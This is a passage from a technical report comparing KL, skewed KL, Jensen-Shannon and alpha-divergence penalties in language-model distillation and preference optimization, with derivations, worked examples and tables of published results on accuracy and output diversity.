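Skewed KL also differs from the alpha-divergence at its local alpha. Reverse KL was infinite for the three policies in the earlier three-outcome example, but skewed reverse KL with s = 0.1 can rank them, giving 0.41 for the tilted policy, 0.53 for the even one and 0.64 for the peaked one. Its local alpha is 0.2, but the alpha-divergence at 0.2 ranks the peaked policy (1.16) ahead of the even one (1.77). The rankings differ because the skew caps the penalty for the even policy's invalid outputs.

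### Gradients and the choice of skew in distillation

Most of the experimental evidence on skewed KL comes from distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In this report's terms, the student is the policy and the teacher is the target, so distillation is a case of matching placement. The teacher's next-token probabilities are directly available, so training can compare the two models over the whole vocabulary at each position.

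Ko and colleagues introduced skewed KL into this setting to stabilise the gradient. Under forward KL, the gradient multiplies the direction that raises π(y) by p(y)/π(y), which explodes when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher considers likely. The skewed version multiplies it by

(1 − s) p(y) / [ s p(y) + (1 − s) π(y) ],

which never exceeds (1 − s)/s. Suppose that the teacher gives a token probability 0.4 and the student gives it 0.0001. The ordinary factor is 4,000, while the skewed factor at s = 0.1 is just under 9.

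Skewing reverse KL has a more limited effect. The ordinary factor, log(π/p) + 1, grows without limit when the student overproduces a token, and the skewed factor levels off at log(1/s). For a token that the student has nearly dropped, both factors still go to minus infinity, although only logarithmically. (The paper prints these factors with a stray minus sign.)

A larger skew is not always better. For s below 1/8, Ko and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error from estimating the divergence with a finite sample. More skew reduces this error but also shrinks the gradient, and modern optimisers largely undo that shrinkage by rescaling. After adjusting for the shrinkage, Ko and colleagues find the smallest error at s = 0.1.

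They then distilled GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, into a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion, using about 14,000 instruction-following examples. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. The results below are their scores averaged over the five test sets.

| s | Skewed forward KL: local alpha | ROUGE-L | Skewed reverse KL: local alpha | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
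| 0 | 1 | 18.9 | 0 | 19.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 0.2 | 21.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 21.3 | 0.6 | 21.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20.9 | 1 | 20.9 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 20.2 | 1.4 | 18.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 15.7 |

Skewed forward and reverse KL both scored highest on average at s = 0.1, though not on every test set. Skewed reverse KL did best at s = 0.5 on the Dolly test set and at s = 0 on the Vicuna set. Generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence with w = 0.1 (0.9 in the paper, which puts the weight on the teacher) averaged 20.8, above both ordinary KLs and below both skewed ones.

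Local alpha predicts these scores poorly. The two best settings have local alphas of 0.8 and 0.2 but the same average score. Skewed forward KL at s = 0.5 has the same local alpha as ordinary reverse KL and scores 1.6 points higher. This pattern is consistent with the skew helping by limiting extreme ratios, and with the direction of the KL mattering less. Ko and colleagues also found no consistent trend when they blended the two skewed losses and shifted weight from one to the other, which fits the same explanation. However, the results come from a small model, and the five random seeds behind each score varied the sampled answers, not the training run.

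The skewed loss also worked well with old samples. Reusing stored student outputs, instead of generating new ones at each step, lowered the Dolly score of an existing Jensen-Shannon method from 23.75 to 22.89. The score of the complete DistiLLM method, which uses skewed KL, fell only from 26.37 to 26.12.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly used skewed KL as one part of a larger method. DistiLLM-2, a 2025 successor to DistiLLM, applies skewed forward KL to the teacher's responses and skewed reverse KL to the student's, and changes s during training. *SelecTKD* (Huang, Song et al., 2025) tested DistiLLM-2 by distilling a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model into a 1.5-billion-parameter one. DistiLLM-2's average win rate over three instruction-following benchmarks was 58.7%, compared with 56.4% for the original DistiLLM and 41.2% for standard distillation. These methods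 differ in their training data as well as their losses, so the gap to standard distillation does not measure the effect of the skew.

When Huang and colleagues held the data and training budget fixed, forward, reverse and skewed KL ended with similar performance, although they converged at different speeds and the skewed losses kept a small lead. They conclude that which tokens the student learns from matters more than which of these losses is used. Their method gives almost no weight to tokens where the student's proposal fails a check against the teacher, and it raised DistiLLM-2's average by 0.8 points. They also argue that the KL losses share a final solution, but this holds only if the student can represent the teacher's distribution.

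In *Distilling What Matters*, Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) found a clearer advantage. They trained student models on the models' own outputs across five teacher-student pairs and averaged ROUGE-L over four instruction-following test sets.

| Teacher and student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Skewed reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL to GPT-2 Base | 17.0 | 18.0 | 19.3 |
| GPT-2 XL to GPT-2 Large | 16.1 | 15.1 | 17.9 |
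| OPT-2.7B to OPT-125M | 16.1 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B to Gemma-2-2B | 16.3 | 16.8 | 16.5 |
| OpenLLaMA2-7B to 3B | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Mean | 17.6 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

Skewed reverse KL had the best mean of the fixed losses, but its advantage over reverse KL was largest with the two GPT-2 students and disappeared with Gemma and OpenLLaMA. A method that chooses forward or reverse KL for each token, depending on which model is more confident, reached a mean of 20.1 without skew.

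Results on mathematics and code are less favourable. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation*, distilled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model into a 1.5-billion-parameter one and measured pass@1, the share of problems solved with a single answer, averaged over seven benchmarks. Standard distillation scored 57.2%, compared with 56.5% for skewed forward KL on the teacher's partial solutions and 56.2% for skewed reverse KL on the student's. Using both skewed losses gave 57.9%. One of the benchmarks has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by almost half a point.

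In Saadi and Wang's code experiment, the student scored 67.0% before any distillation and 66.2% after standard distillation. The two skewed losses averaged 65.9% and 65.5%, and combining them lowered the average to 64.7%. The skewed losses on their own gave no clear benefit in mathematics either. Scores rose to 60.0% in mathematics and 67.7% in code when Saadi and Wang weighted each token by how a separate reward model rated the student's proposed next step relative to the teacher's.

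### From distillation to preference optimization

The upper bounds on skewed KL are mathematical, so they also hold in preference optimization. It is less clear that the benefit measured in distillation carries over, because ROUGE-L, win rates and pass@1 measure the quality of answers, not the variety among repeated answers to one prompt. A skewed loss that raises these scores might increase or reduce diversity.

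Forming the mixture can also be difficult because it requires normalized probabilities from both distributions. A teacher or reference model supplies these, but the reward-tilted target of RLHF includes a normalizing constant Z(x) that is hard to compute. Developers can minimize ordinary reverse KL without computing Z(x). In a mixture, however, Z(x) determines how much each component contributes, so they would have to estimate it or restrict the comparison to a small set of sampled responses.

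Skewed KL needs no such estimate when used as a penalty, but its ceilings may make it less effective. With s = 0.1, f' for skewed reverse KL has almost reached its maximum by u = 100. Raising a response from 100 to 10,000 times its reference probability then barely increases the marginal penalty, whereas ordinary reverse KL adds 4.6. Skewed forward KL also has a finite slope at u = 0, so the ideal policy can drop a poorly rewarded response entirely. A loss that is more stable for imitation can therefore restrain a policy less effectively when the policy is exploiting a reward model.

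Ko and colleagues left preference optimization to future work, and later papers have used mixtures in related ways. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Moeini, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pools student and teacher samples so that no sample receives an arbitrarily large importance weight. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea directly to preference data.

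Their method, RDRO, treats the reference as a mixture of a distribution of preferred responses, p⁺, and a distribution of rejected ones, p⁻:

π₀ = s p⁺ + (1 − s) p⁻.

Here s, which the paper calls alpha, is the chance that an annotator would label a response from the reference as preferred, and the method assumes this chance is the same for every prompt. Then p⁺/π₀ never exceeds 1/s, by the same argument that limits skewed KL. Training fits the policy's ratio π/π₀ to p⁺/π₀ with a logistic loss. The gradient raises the probability of a preferred response only until it reaches 1/s times its probability under the reference, which is twice at s = 0.5 and ten times at s = 0.1. A larger s therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference, and the method needs no separate KL penalty.

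Takahashi and colleagues designed RDRO to repair an earlier method that used the ratio p⁻/p⁺. That ratio has no upper limit and caused gradient spikes, and the earlier method's fix for them removed the guarantee that the policy would converge to p⁺ with enough data. RDRO restores the guarantee and limits each sample's weight to between −1 and s for preferred responses and between 0 and 1 − s for rejected ones. Unlike skewed KL, RDRO mixes preferred with rejected responses, so its mixture stays fixed while the policy changes.

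## What the ideal policy looks like under each setting of the penalty

The penalty determines the ideal policy, the one that perfect training would reach. A short derivation gives this policy for any f-divergence and also produces the f-DPO loss. We can then check whether penalties other than reverse KL preserve more diversity.

### From the penalty to the ideal policy

For a single prompt, the problem is to choose probabilities π(y) that maximise

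Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π₀(y) f( π(y)/π₀(y) ),

where the probabilities must sum to one and none may be negative. Wang and colleagues solve this with Lagrange multipliers, extra variables that put a price on breaking each constraint. One multiplier, λ, keeps the sum at one. Each response also has its own multiplier μ(y) ≥ 0, which stops its probability from going below zero. At the optimum,

r(y) − β f'(u(y)) − λ + μ(y) = 0, with u = π/π₀.

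The multiplier μ(y) is zero for every response with positive probability, a rule known as complementary slackness. For every response that the ideal policy can produce, then,

r(y) = β f'(u(y)) + λ.

The constant λ depends on the prompt but not on the response. For the alpha family, solving for π gives

π(y) = π₀(y) [ β / ( α (c − r(y)) ) ]^(1/α),

where c is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. At alpha = 1 this is the forward KL formula given earlier, with c in the place of Λ. As alpha approaches 0 it becomes the exponential formula of reverse KL.

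The exponent 1/α determines how strongly training can suppress poor responses under the penalty. Under forward KL, a response's density ratio is inversely proportional to its shortfall c − r, so doubling the shortfall halves the ratio. At α = 0.5, doubling the shortfall divides the ratio by four. Under reverse KL, the ratio falls exponentially rather than as a power law, shrinking by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every additional β of reward gap.

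### The f-DPO loss

As in ordinary DPO, only reward differences matter, so λ cancels. Putting the trainable policy in the place of the ideal one gives the f-DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β f'(u_chosen) − β f'(u_rejected) ),

averaged over the preference pairs. With f'(u) = log u + 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

Wang and colleagues point out that a more obvious derivation, which uses a multiplicative normalizing constant Z(x) for the policy, fails because Z(x) ends up inside f'. Under reverse KL, the logarithm turns Z(x) into a separate term that cancels. Under other divergences, Z(x) stays inside f' and would have to be estimated. Keeping track of the multipliers avoids this problem, provided that every μ(y) is zero.

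Their Theorem 1 guarantees this under three conditions: the reference gives every valid response a positive probability, f' is invertible, and f' is undefined at 0. For the divergences they recommend, f' falls to minus infinity as u approaches 0, so giving a response zero probability is never optimal. Forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and the alpha-divergences between 0 and 1 all qualify.

The theorem excludes total variation, because its f' takes only two values and so has no inverse. It also excludes the chi-squared divergence with f(u) = (u − 1)², because f'(u) = 2(u − 1) is finite at zero, where it equals −2. For example, if two responses have equal reference probability, beta = 1 and the reward gap is 10, the ideal chi-squared policy gives the worse response zero probability, leaving density ratios of 2 and 0. The loss formula would then imply a reward gap of 4 instead of 10. The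 theorem also excludes skewed forward KL and negative values of alpha, because their slopes at zero are finite too.

The choice of f' also affects how f-DPO can fit a preference pair. Predicting a 73% preference for the chosen response requires a reward gap of 1. If beta is 0.1 and the chosen response stays at its reference probability, reaching that gap under reverse KL means the policy must make the rejected response about 22,000 times less likely than the reference does. The factor is 36 at alpha = 0.5 and 11 under forward KL.

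Under forward KL, raising the chosen response's probability can add at most β to the implied gap, because f' levels off. At β = 0.1, that moves the predicted preference from 50% to at most 52.5%. Forward KL f-DPO therefore has to fit most strong preferences by lowering the rejected response's probability.

### Two worked examples at beta = 1

In the first example, the reference prefers the response with the lowest reward.

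| Response | Reward | Reference | Reverse KL | Alpha = 0.5 | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.600 | 0.279 | 0.271 | 0.272 |
| B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.379 | 0.308 | 0.248 |
| C | 2 | 0.100 | 0.343 | 0.421 | 0.480 |
| Expected reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.21 |

The relation r = β f'(u) + λ provides a check. At β = 1, f' must rise by 1 from A to B and again from B to C. For forward KL, f'(u) is −1/u, which equals −2.21, −1.21 and −0.21 at the density ratios 0.453, 0.828 and 4.80. For reverse KL, f'(u) is log u plus a constant, and log u equals −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23.

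Forward KL, though supposedly mass-covering, moves the policy furthest toward the best response, C. C is rare under the reference, so favouring it requires a large density ratio, which forward KL penalises less than reverse KL does.

The second example has two responses that are equally likely under the reference, with a reward gap of 10.

| | Reverse KL | Alpha = 0.5 | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
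| Probability of the worse response | 0.00005 | 0.015 | 0.048 |
| Chance that 64 samples include it | 0.3% | 63% | 96% |
| Expected reward lost to it | 0.0005 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

Reverse KL gives the most reward here. No response has a density ratio above 2, so the difference comes from how much probability each penalty leaves on the poor response. Keeping that response helps if the reward model has underrated it, and otherwise wastes samples. A Jensen-Shannon penalty, scaled to match the others' strength near the reference, would give the poor response a probability of about 0.002, between the values for reverse KL and alpha = 0.5.

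### Comparing penalties at equal reward

In these examples, different penalties with the same beta give different expected rewards, and their ranking reverses from one example to the other. All alpha-divergences penalize small departures from the reference equally, but not large ones. A comparison at equal beta therefore mixes the effect of the penalty's shape with the effect of how far it lets the policy move.

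We can remove this difference by adjusting beta so that the ideal policy under every penalty earns an average reward of 1.21 in the first example. The last column gives the entropy, the average of −log π, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly.

| Penalty | Beta | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.81 | 0.213 | 0.366 | 0.421 | 1.061 |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.249 | 0.294 | 0.457 | 1.064 |
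| Forward KL | 1.00 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.480 | 1.052 |

Forward KL puts more probability on both the best and the worst response than the other penalties do, and less on the middle one. The entropies are almost equal, but forward KL has the lowest.

Each ideal policy has the smallest divergence from the reference, as measured by its own penalty, of any policy with the same expected reward, including the ideal policies for other penalties. Otherwise, a policy with the same reward and a smaller divergence would score higher on the penalised objective.

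### Reverse KL and maximum entropy

With a uniform reference, reverse KL's own measure is entropy. If all N possible responses are equally likely under the reference, then

KL(π || π₀) = log N − H(π),

where H is the entropy. Let π* be the ideal policy under reverse KL, and let π be any other policy with the same expected reward. The rewards cancel when one subtracts their objectives:

J(π*) − J(π) = β [ H(π*) − H(π) ].

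The earlier identity between the penalised reward and the distance to the target, which GX-Chen and colleagues also derive, gives the same difference as β KL(π || π*). Therefore

H(π*) − H(π) = KL(π || π*).

The right-hand side is positive unless the two policies are identical, so no other policy with the same expected reward has as much entropy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this uniform-reference case to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where Ziebart derived the exponential formula in 2010. Physicists call this formula the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

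Reverse KL's entropy advantage at equal reward can be small. If the three responses from the first example have equal reference probabilities and keep their rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a forward KL penalty with beta = 1 produces probabilities of 0.133, 0.220 and 0.647, an expected reward of 1.51 and an entropy of 0.882. A reverse KL penalty gives the same expected reward at a beta of about 1.16, with probabilities of 0.111, 0.263 and 0.626 and an entropy of 0.889. The entropy gap of about 0.006 equals the KL divergence between the two policies, consistent with the proof.

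Other penalties can do better on other measures. In this example, forward KL keeps the worst response at 13% instead of 11%. With a uniform reference, its ideal policy has the highest average log π(y) over all responses of any policy with the same expected reward. That average falls sharply if any response becomes very rare, so it reflects how well the policy retains every response, while entropy reflects how evenly the policy spreads probability. Another setting might also produce more entropy in practice if training stops far from the ideal policy.

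Real reference models are far from uniform, so the proof covers only reverse KL to the reference, not entropy. Another penalty can therefore produce more entropy than reverse KL, and alpha = 0.5 produced slightly more in the matched comparison above. But the theory gives no general reason to expect a gain.

### Whether a penalty prevents collapse

Researchers disagree about whether a penalty prevents a policy from collapsing onto a few responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents this. If the reference gives every response a positive probability, so does the exponential formula for the ideal policy, which therefore cannot be deterministic. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse partly to reverse KL and propose using other f-divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that, in common settings, the ideal policy is already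 concentrated under either forward or reverse KL, so training that reaches it would produce the collapse.

The first part of their argument concerns two responses with equal reference probability but different rewards. Under reverse KL, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities in the ideal policy is exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the reward gap. With a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the better response is e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the worse one. The worse response still has positive probability, consistent with the opposing proof, but in practice no one would sample it.

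Other penalties change this ratio greatly. If these are the only two responses, the better one is about 5,100 times as likely at alpha = 0.5 and 200 times as likely under forward KL. Even under forward KL, the better one still has 99.5% of the probability, so someone would need to draw a few hundred samples to notice the difference between the penalties.

Responses often have equal rewards when a program marks answers as correct or incorrect. Under either KL, the ideal policy keeps the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities the same as under the reference. If the reference produces one of them 15 times as often as the other, so does the ideal policy, at every beta. The same holds for every f-divergence that qualifies for f-DPO, because equal rewards imply equal density ratios in the formula r = β f'(u) + λ.

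When rewards are only 0 or 1, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities for all correct answers to a prompt by one factor and for all incorrect answers by another. Only the total probability of correct answers can vary, so for a single prompt, adjusting beta under reverse KL produces the same policies as changing alpha.

They are not redundant across prompts that share one beta. The next table gives the ideal share of correct answers at beta = 0.25.

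| Correct answers under the reference | Reverse KL | Alpha = 0.5 | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 78% | 75% |
| 50% | 98% | 93% | 89% |

The other two settings help much more than reverse KL on the hard prompt but leave more errors on the easy one. A policy trained with either could therefore solve more problems in total without giving more varied correct answers to any one of them.

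An entropy bonus can change the relative probabilities of correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding η times the entropy to the reverse KL objective raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + η). With η equal to β, a ratio of 15 to 1 shrinks to about 3.9 to 1. This flattening also makes rare incorrect answers more likely relative to common ones, and the reward has less influence because the exponential contains r/(β + η) instead of r/β.

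With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, all correct answers become equally likely. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, favour a policy that splits all its probability equally among the correct answers. They prove that if some of those answers stop working, this policy keeps the most probability on the rest in the worst case. By the exponential formula, it is optimal only in the limit as the bonus strength η goes to zero, because each incorrect answer remains exp(−1/η) times as likely as a correct one. The paper instead states that a small enough bonus makes it the exact optimum.

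### A threshold for every fixed penalty

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a related result about reasoning strategies. It defines a strategy as a group of responses that training updates tend to reinforce or suppress together. The theorem assumes that each strategy has a fixed reward and that the reference gives every strategy some probability. Under a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty, for any small ε there is a finite C such that, if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by at least Cβ, the ideal policy gives the best strategy a probability of at least 1 − ε.

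The relation between rewards and density ratios gives a short proof that covers other f-divergences as well. Let q be the reference's probability of the best strategy. Suppose that the ideal policy gave this strategy less than 1 − ε. Its density ratio would be below (1 − ε)/q, and at least one other strategy would have a ratio above ε/(1 − q). The reward gap between these two strategies would then be less than

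β [ f'( (1 − ε)/q ) − f'( ε/(1 − q) ) ].

If the actual gap is at least this large, the supposition must be false. The expression is finite whenever f' is finite at positive density ratios, so changing alpha moves the threshold but never removes it. The next table shows the gap at which the best of four strategies, all equally likely under the reference, reaches 99%.

| Penalty | Sufficient reward gap, in multiples of beta |
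|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 5.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon, scaled to match the others near the reference | 8.2 |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 16.3 |
| Forward KL | 74.7 |

Without the rescaling, ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence reaches its threshold at a reward gap of only 2.1β, sooner than reverse KL. A reward gap of 0.1 equals 10β when β is 0.01. That exceeds the threshold for reverse KL, while forward KL still gives the best strategy 93% of the probability. When β is 0.001, the same gap exceeds the threshold for every penalty in the table.

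The theorem's main weakness is that it assumes one fixed reward per strategy. Take two strategies that are equally likely under the reference, one correct 90% of the time and the other 80%. If their rewards are fixed at 0.9 and 0.8, a reverse KL penalty with beta = 0.01 makes the first about 22,000 times as likely as the second. But a policy that could adjust the probability of every response separately would discard the incorrect responses within each strategy, and its ideal split between the two strategies would be 9 to 8, or 53% and 47%.

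The extent to which the theorem applies therefore depends on how strongly training links responses that use the same strategy. Huang and colleagues found some evidence of such links in correct solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Training updates linked solutions that used the same method much more strongly than solutions that used different methods. They also report that in runs with KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties, accuracy on a mathematics contest eventually dropped abruptly. This agrees with their prediction, but a drop in accuracy alone does not show that the ideal policy was concentrated.

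### Collapse that comes from training

A trained policy can also lose diversity that the ideal policy would keep. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. They tried several betas and random seeds, and in all but one of the ordinary runs the model settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The ideal policy would have kept the base model's ratio between the two, so a run that settled on 2 cannot have reached it.

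Lochab and colleagues explain how such a drift can arise without a penalty. All correct answers then earn the same reward, so chance decides which ones survive. At each step the policy produces a batch of answers, and the correct answers that appear more often receive more reinforcement. The expected change in the log ratio of two correct answers' probabilities is proportional to the difference between those probabilities, so a small lead grows. In a toy model with three correct answers, this process selected an arbitrary one even when all three started out equally likely.

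The losing answers soon become too rare to recover. A batch of 16 samples has only a 15% chance of including an answer with a probability of 1%, and training cannot reinforce an answer that isn't sampled. A KL penalty would push the policy back toward the reference's ratio, but this push weakens as beta decreases. Lochab and colleagues set beta to zero in their experiments, so they did not measure how large it would have to be to stop the drift.

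The code may also implement a different penalty from the one its developers intended. GX-Chen and colleagues, citing Tang and Munos, note that the widely used reinforcement-learning method GRPO may have estimated forward KL by accident.

### Raising beta and what it costs

Raising beta addresses the theorem about strategies and the first part of GX-Chen's argument, because both depend on reward gaps that are large relative to beta, and a strong enough penalty keeps any policy near the reference. It does not address the second part, because equally rewarded answers keep the same probability ratio as in the reference at every beta. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts that KL can oppose the collapse but stresses that it needs careful tuning, because maximising expected reward pushes the policy towards collapse.

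*When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) solves the case where the reference is a mixture of Gaussians and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target point. Suppose the reference is the earlier two-peaked distribution, with peaks at −4 and 4, and the target is at 4. Under reverse KL, the left peak keeps 35% of the probability at beta = 100, 5% at beta = 20, and about one part in ten million at beta = 2. As beta falls, both peaks also become narrower, and the left one moves toward the target.

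A higher beta keeps bad responses along with good ones. Suppose there are 100 equally likely responses. One has a reward of 1, another has 0.9, and the other 98 have 0. The table shows what happens when beta is just high enough to keep the second-best response half as likely as the best.

| Penalty | Beta needed | Best | Second-best | The 98 poor responses together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.14 | 63% | 31% | 6% |
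| Alpha = 0.5 | 0.53 | 19% | 10% | 71% |
| Forward KL | 0.96 | 10% | 5% | 86% |

Reverse KL preserves the second-best response while putting far less probability on poor responses than any of the other penalties. The others suppress poor responses slowly, and when there are many of them, their small probabilities add up. Even under reverse KL, raising beta further puts much more probability on poor responses. Keeping the second-best response 90% as likely as the best takes a beta of about 0.95 and leaves 95% of the probability on the poor responses. GX-Chen and colleagues observed the same trade-off in a toy experiment with 100 tokens, where a high beta covered the good tokens better, though still imperfectly, and put more probability on the bad ones.

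Beta also cannot balance every pair of good responses at once. Under reverse KL, two responses become equally likely only if

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β [ log π₀(y₁) − log π₀(y₂) ].

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a response with a reward of 0.75 has a reference probability of about 1.7%, and one with a reward of 1 has about 0.26%. The ideal policy makes them equally likely when beta is about 0.13, and favours the higher-reward response only when beta is lower. Another pair would generally need a different beta, and if two responses have equal rewards but unequal reference probabilities, no positive beta makes them equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the rewards rather than the penalty, adding a bonus for good responses that the reference rarely produces.

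## Measured results when the divergence is a penalty

The ideal policies above assume perfect training, so they don't show how much a different penalty changes a real model. Wang and colleagues ran the first sweep of alpha in preference optimization to find out. They trained models with the f-DPO loss under reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon, forward KL and several alpha settings, then measured how well the outputs agreed with human preferences and how varied they were.

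### Film reviews on IMDB

The first task was to write film reviews with positive sentiment. GPT-2-large was the base model, beta was 0.1, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Entropy was lowest with reverse KL, followed by Jensen-Shannon, the alpha settings, and forward KL. Every penalty used the same beta, so this order reflects both the shape of each penalty and how far the policy moved under it.

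Wang and colleagues also compared f-DPO with two forms of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. One form subtracts the divergence from the reward of each sampled response, while the other keeps it as a separate term in the loss. f-DPO achieved higher reward than either form at a given divergence, even though PPO could train directly on the classifier's scores and was tried at four penalty strengths.

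PPO did better with the separate term, except under reverse KL. PPO learns a value function, which predicts the reward still to come, and the other penalties make that reward vary widely. Suppose the policy samples a response that is 100 times as likely under the reference as under the policy. The formulas in the f-DPO appendix give this sample a penalty of −4.6 under reverse KL, 64 under Jensen-Shannon and 461 under forward KL. The average over many samples is correct, but a few rare samples dominate it. f-DPO avoids this problem because it never estimates the divergence.

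### Accuracy and entropy on Anthropic HH

For the second task, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. The table gives the results at a sampling temperature of 1.

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Change from row above | Entropy | Change from row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
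| Reverse KL | 67.19 | | 12.25 | |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80 | −0.39 | 12.31 | +0.06 |
| Alpha = 0.3 | 59.77 | −7.03 | 12.85 | +0.54 |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 61.72 | +1.95 | 12.90 | +0.05 |
| Alpha = 0.7 | 57.42 | −4.30 | 12.98 | +0.08 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | −3.12 | 13.01 | +0.03 |

Jensen-Shannon gives almost the same results as reverse KL. Moving from there to alpha = 0.3 accounts for more than half of the total loss in accuracy and about 70% of the total gain in entropy. The trade-off is much worse past alpha = 0.5, where moving to forward KL lowers accuracy by 7.4 points and raises entropy by only 0.11. Accuracy does not fall steadily. Alpha = 0.5 has both higher accuracy and higher entropy than alpha = 0.3, so these figures give no reason to choose 0.3.

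That last comparison may be noise. Wang and colleagues report no error bars, but all six accuracies are multiples of 1/256 (172, 171, 153, 158, 147 and 139 correct), which suggests a test on 256 preference pairs. If so, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, and the rise from 0.3 to 0.5 is a difference of only five pairs. The gap between reverse and forward KL is 33 pairs, which is less likely to be noise. Forward KL's 54.3% is only 1.4 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

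Wang and colleagues never define accuracy. It is probably the share of held-out pairs in which the policy assigns the chosen response a higher implied reward than the rejected one, since their calibration test on the same data also compares scores for the two recorded responses. Because f' increases with u, this accuracy only checks whether training raised the chosen response's probability, relative to the reference, more than the rejected one's. On this reading, the accuracy column describes how well a model ranks existing responses, which requires no generation, while the entropy column describes the responses it generates.

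The divergences rank differently when judged by the text their models generate. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. GPT-4 preferred Jensen-Shannon to reverse KL, even though reverse KL had slightly higher accuracy. It also preferred Jensen-Shannon to the alpha-divergence, and slightly preferred the alpha-divergence to forward KL. The models were weak, however. In one printed example, the Jensen-Shannon model beats its PPO counterpart with an answer that repeats the same sentence about protein synthesis at least three times.

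### Why Jensen-Shannon falls beside reverse KL

Jensen-Shannon's results do not fall among those of the alpha settings, even though it matches alpha = 0.5 near the reference. Its behaviour far from the reference may explain this, though Wang and colleagues do not test that explanation. In the earlier example of a reward gap of 1 at beta = 0.1, the policy must make the rejected response about 44,000 times less likely under Jensen-Shannon and 22,000 times under reverse KL, but only about 100 times at alpha = 0.3, 36 at 0.5, 20 at 0.7 and 11 under forward KL. The large gap is between Jensen-Shannon and alpha = 0.3, as it is in the table.

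The cause is how f' behaves when the density ratio u is low. It falls logarithmically under reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon, but as a power of u under the alpha settings. With a power law, a modest drop in the rejected response's probability is enough to make the loss small, so training stops moving the policy while it is still close to the reference.

This explanation holds only if most density ratios in the training data are below 1, because Jensen-Shannon resembles forward KL above 1. DPO-style training often produces such low ratios. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this training rapidly lowers the probability of the rejected response and usually lowers that of the chosen response too, a problem called likelihood displacement.

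If the explanation is right, a higher alpha preserves entropy partly by making training stop sooner. Reverse KL with a larger beta would also keep the policy closer to the reference. The HH results include no sweep over beta, so they do not show whether reverse KL could match the accuracy of alpha = 0.3 at the same entropy.

### Diversity at other temperatures

Wang and colleagues repeated the diversity measurements at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4. Self-BLEU measures the overlap among sampled responses, so lower values mean more diversity. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, so higher values mean more diversity.

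| Penalty | Self-BLEU at 0.6 | at 1.0 | at 1.4 | Distinct-2 at 0.6 | at 1.0 | at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.798 | 0.062 | 0.151 | 0.657 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.868 | 0.878 | 0.800 | 0.066 | 0.159 | 0.644 |
| Alpha = 0.3 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.090 | 0.199 | 0.695 |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 0.858 | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.095 | 0.206 | 0.669 |
| Alpha = 0.7 | 0.856 | 0.839 | 0.754 | 0.091 | 0.202 | 0.666 |
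| Forward KL | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.757 | 0.093 | 0.210 | 0.708 |

Forward KL and the alpha settings produce more diverse outputs than Jensen-Shannon and reverse KL at every temperature. Jensen-Shannon has no consistent diversity advantage over reverse KL, and at temperature 1.4 its outputs are slightly less diverse on both metrics. The diversity ranking of the alpha settings changes with the temperature and the metric.

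Small differences in self-BLEU deserve little weight. A higher temperature should reduce overlap between outputs and so lower self-BLEU, but with reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon, self-BLEU rises by about 0.01 between temperatures 0.6 and 1.0.

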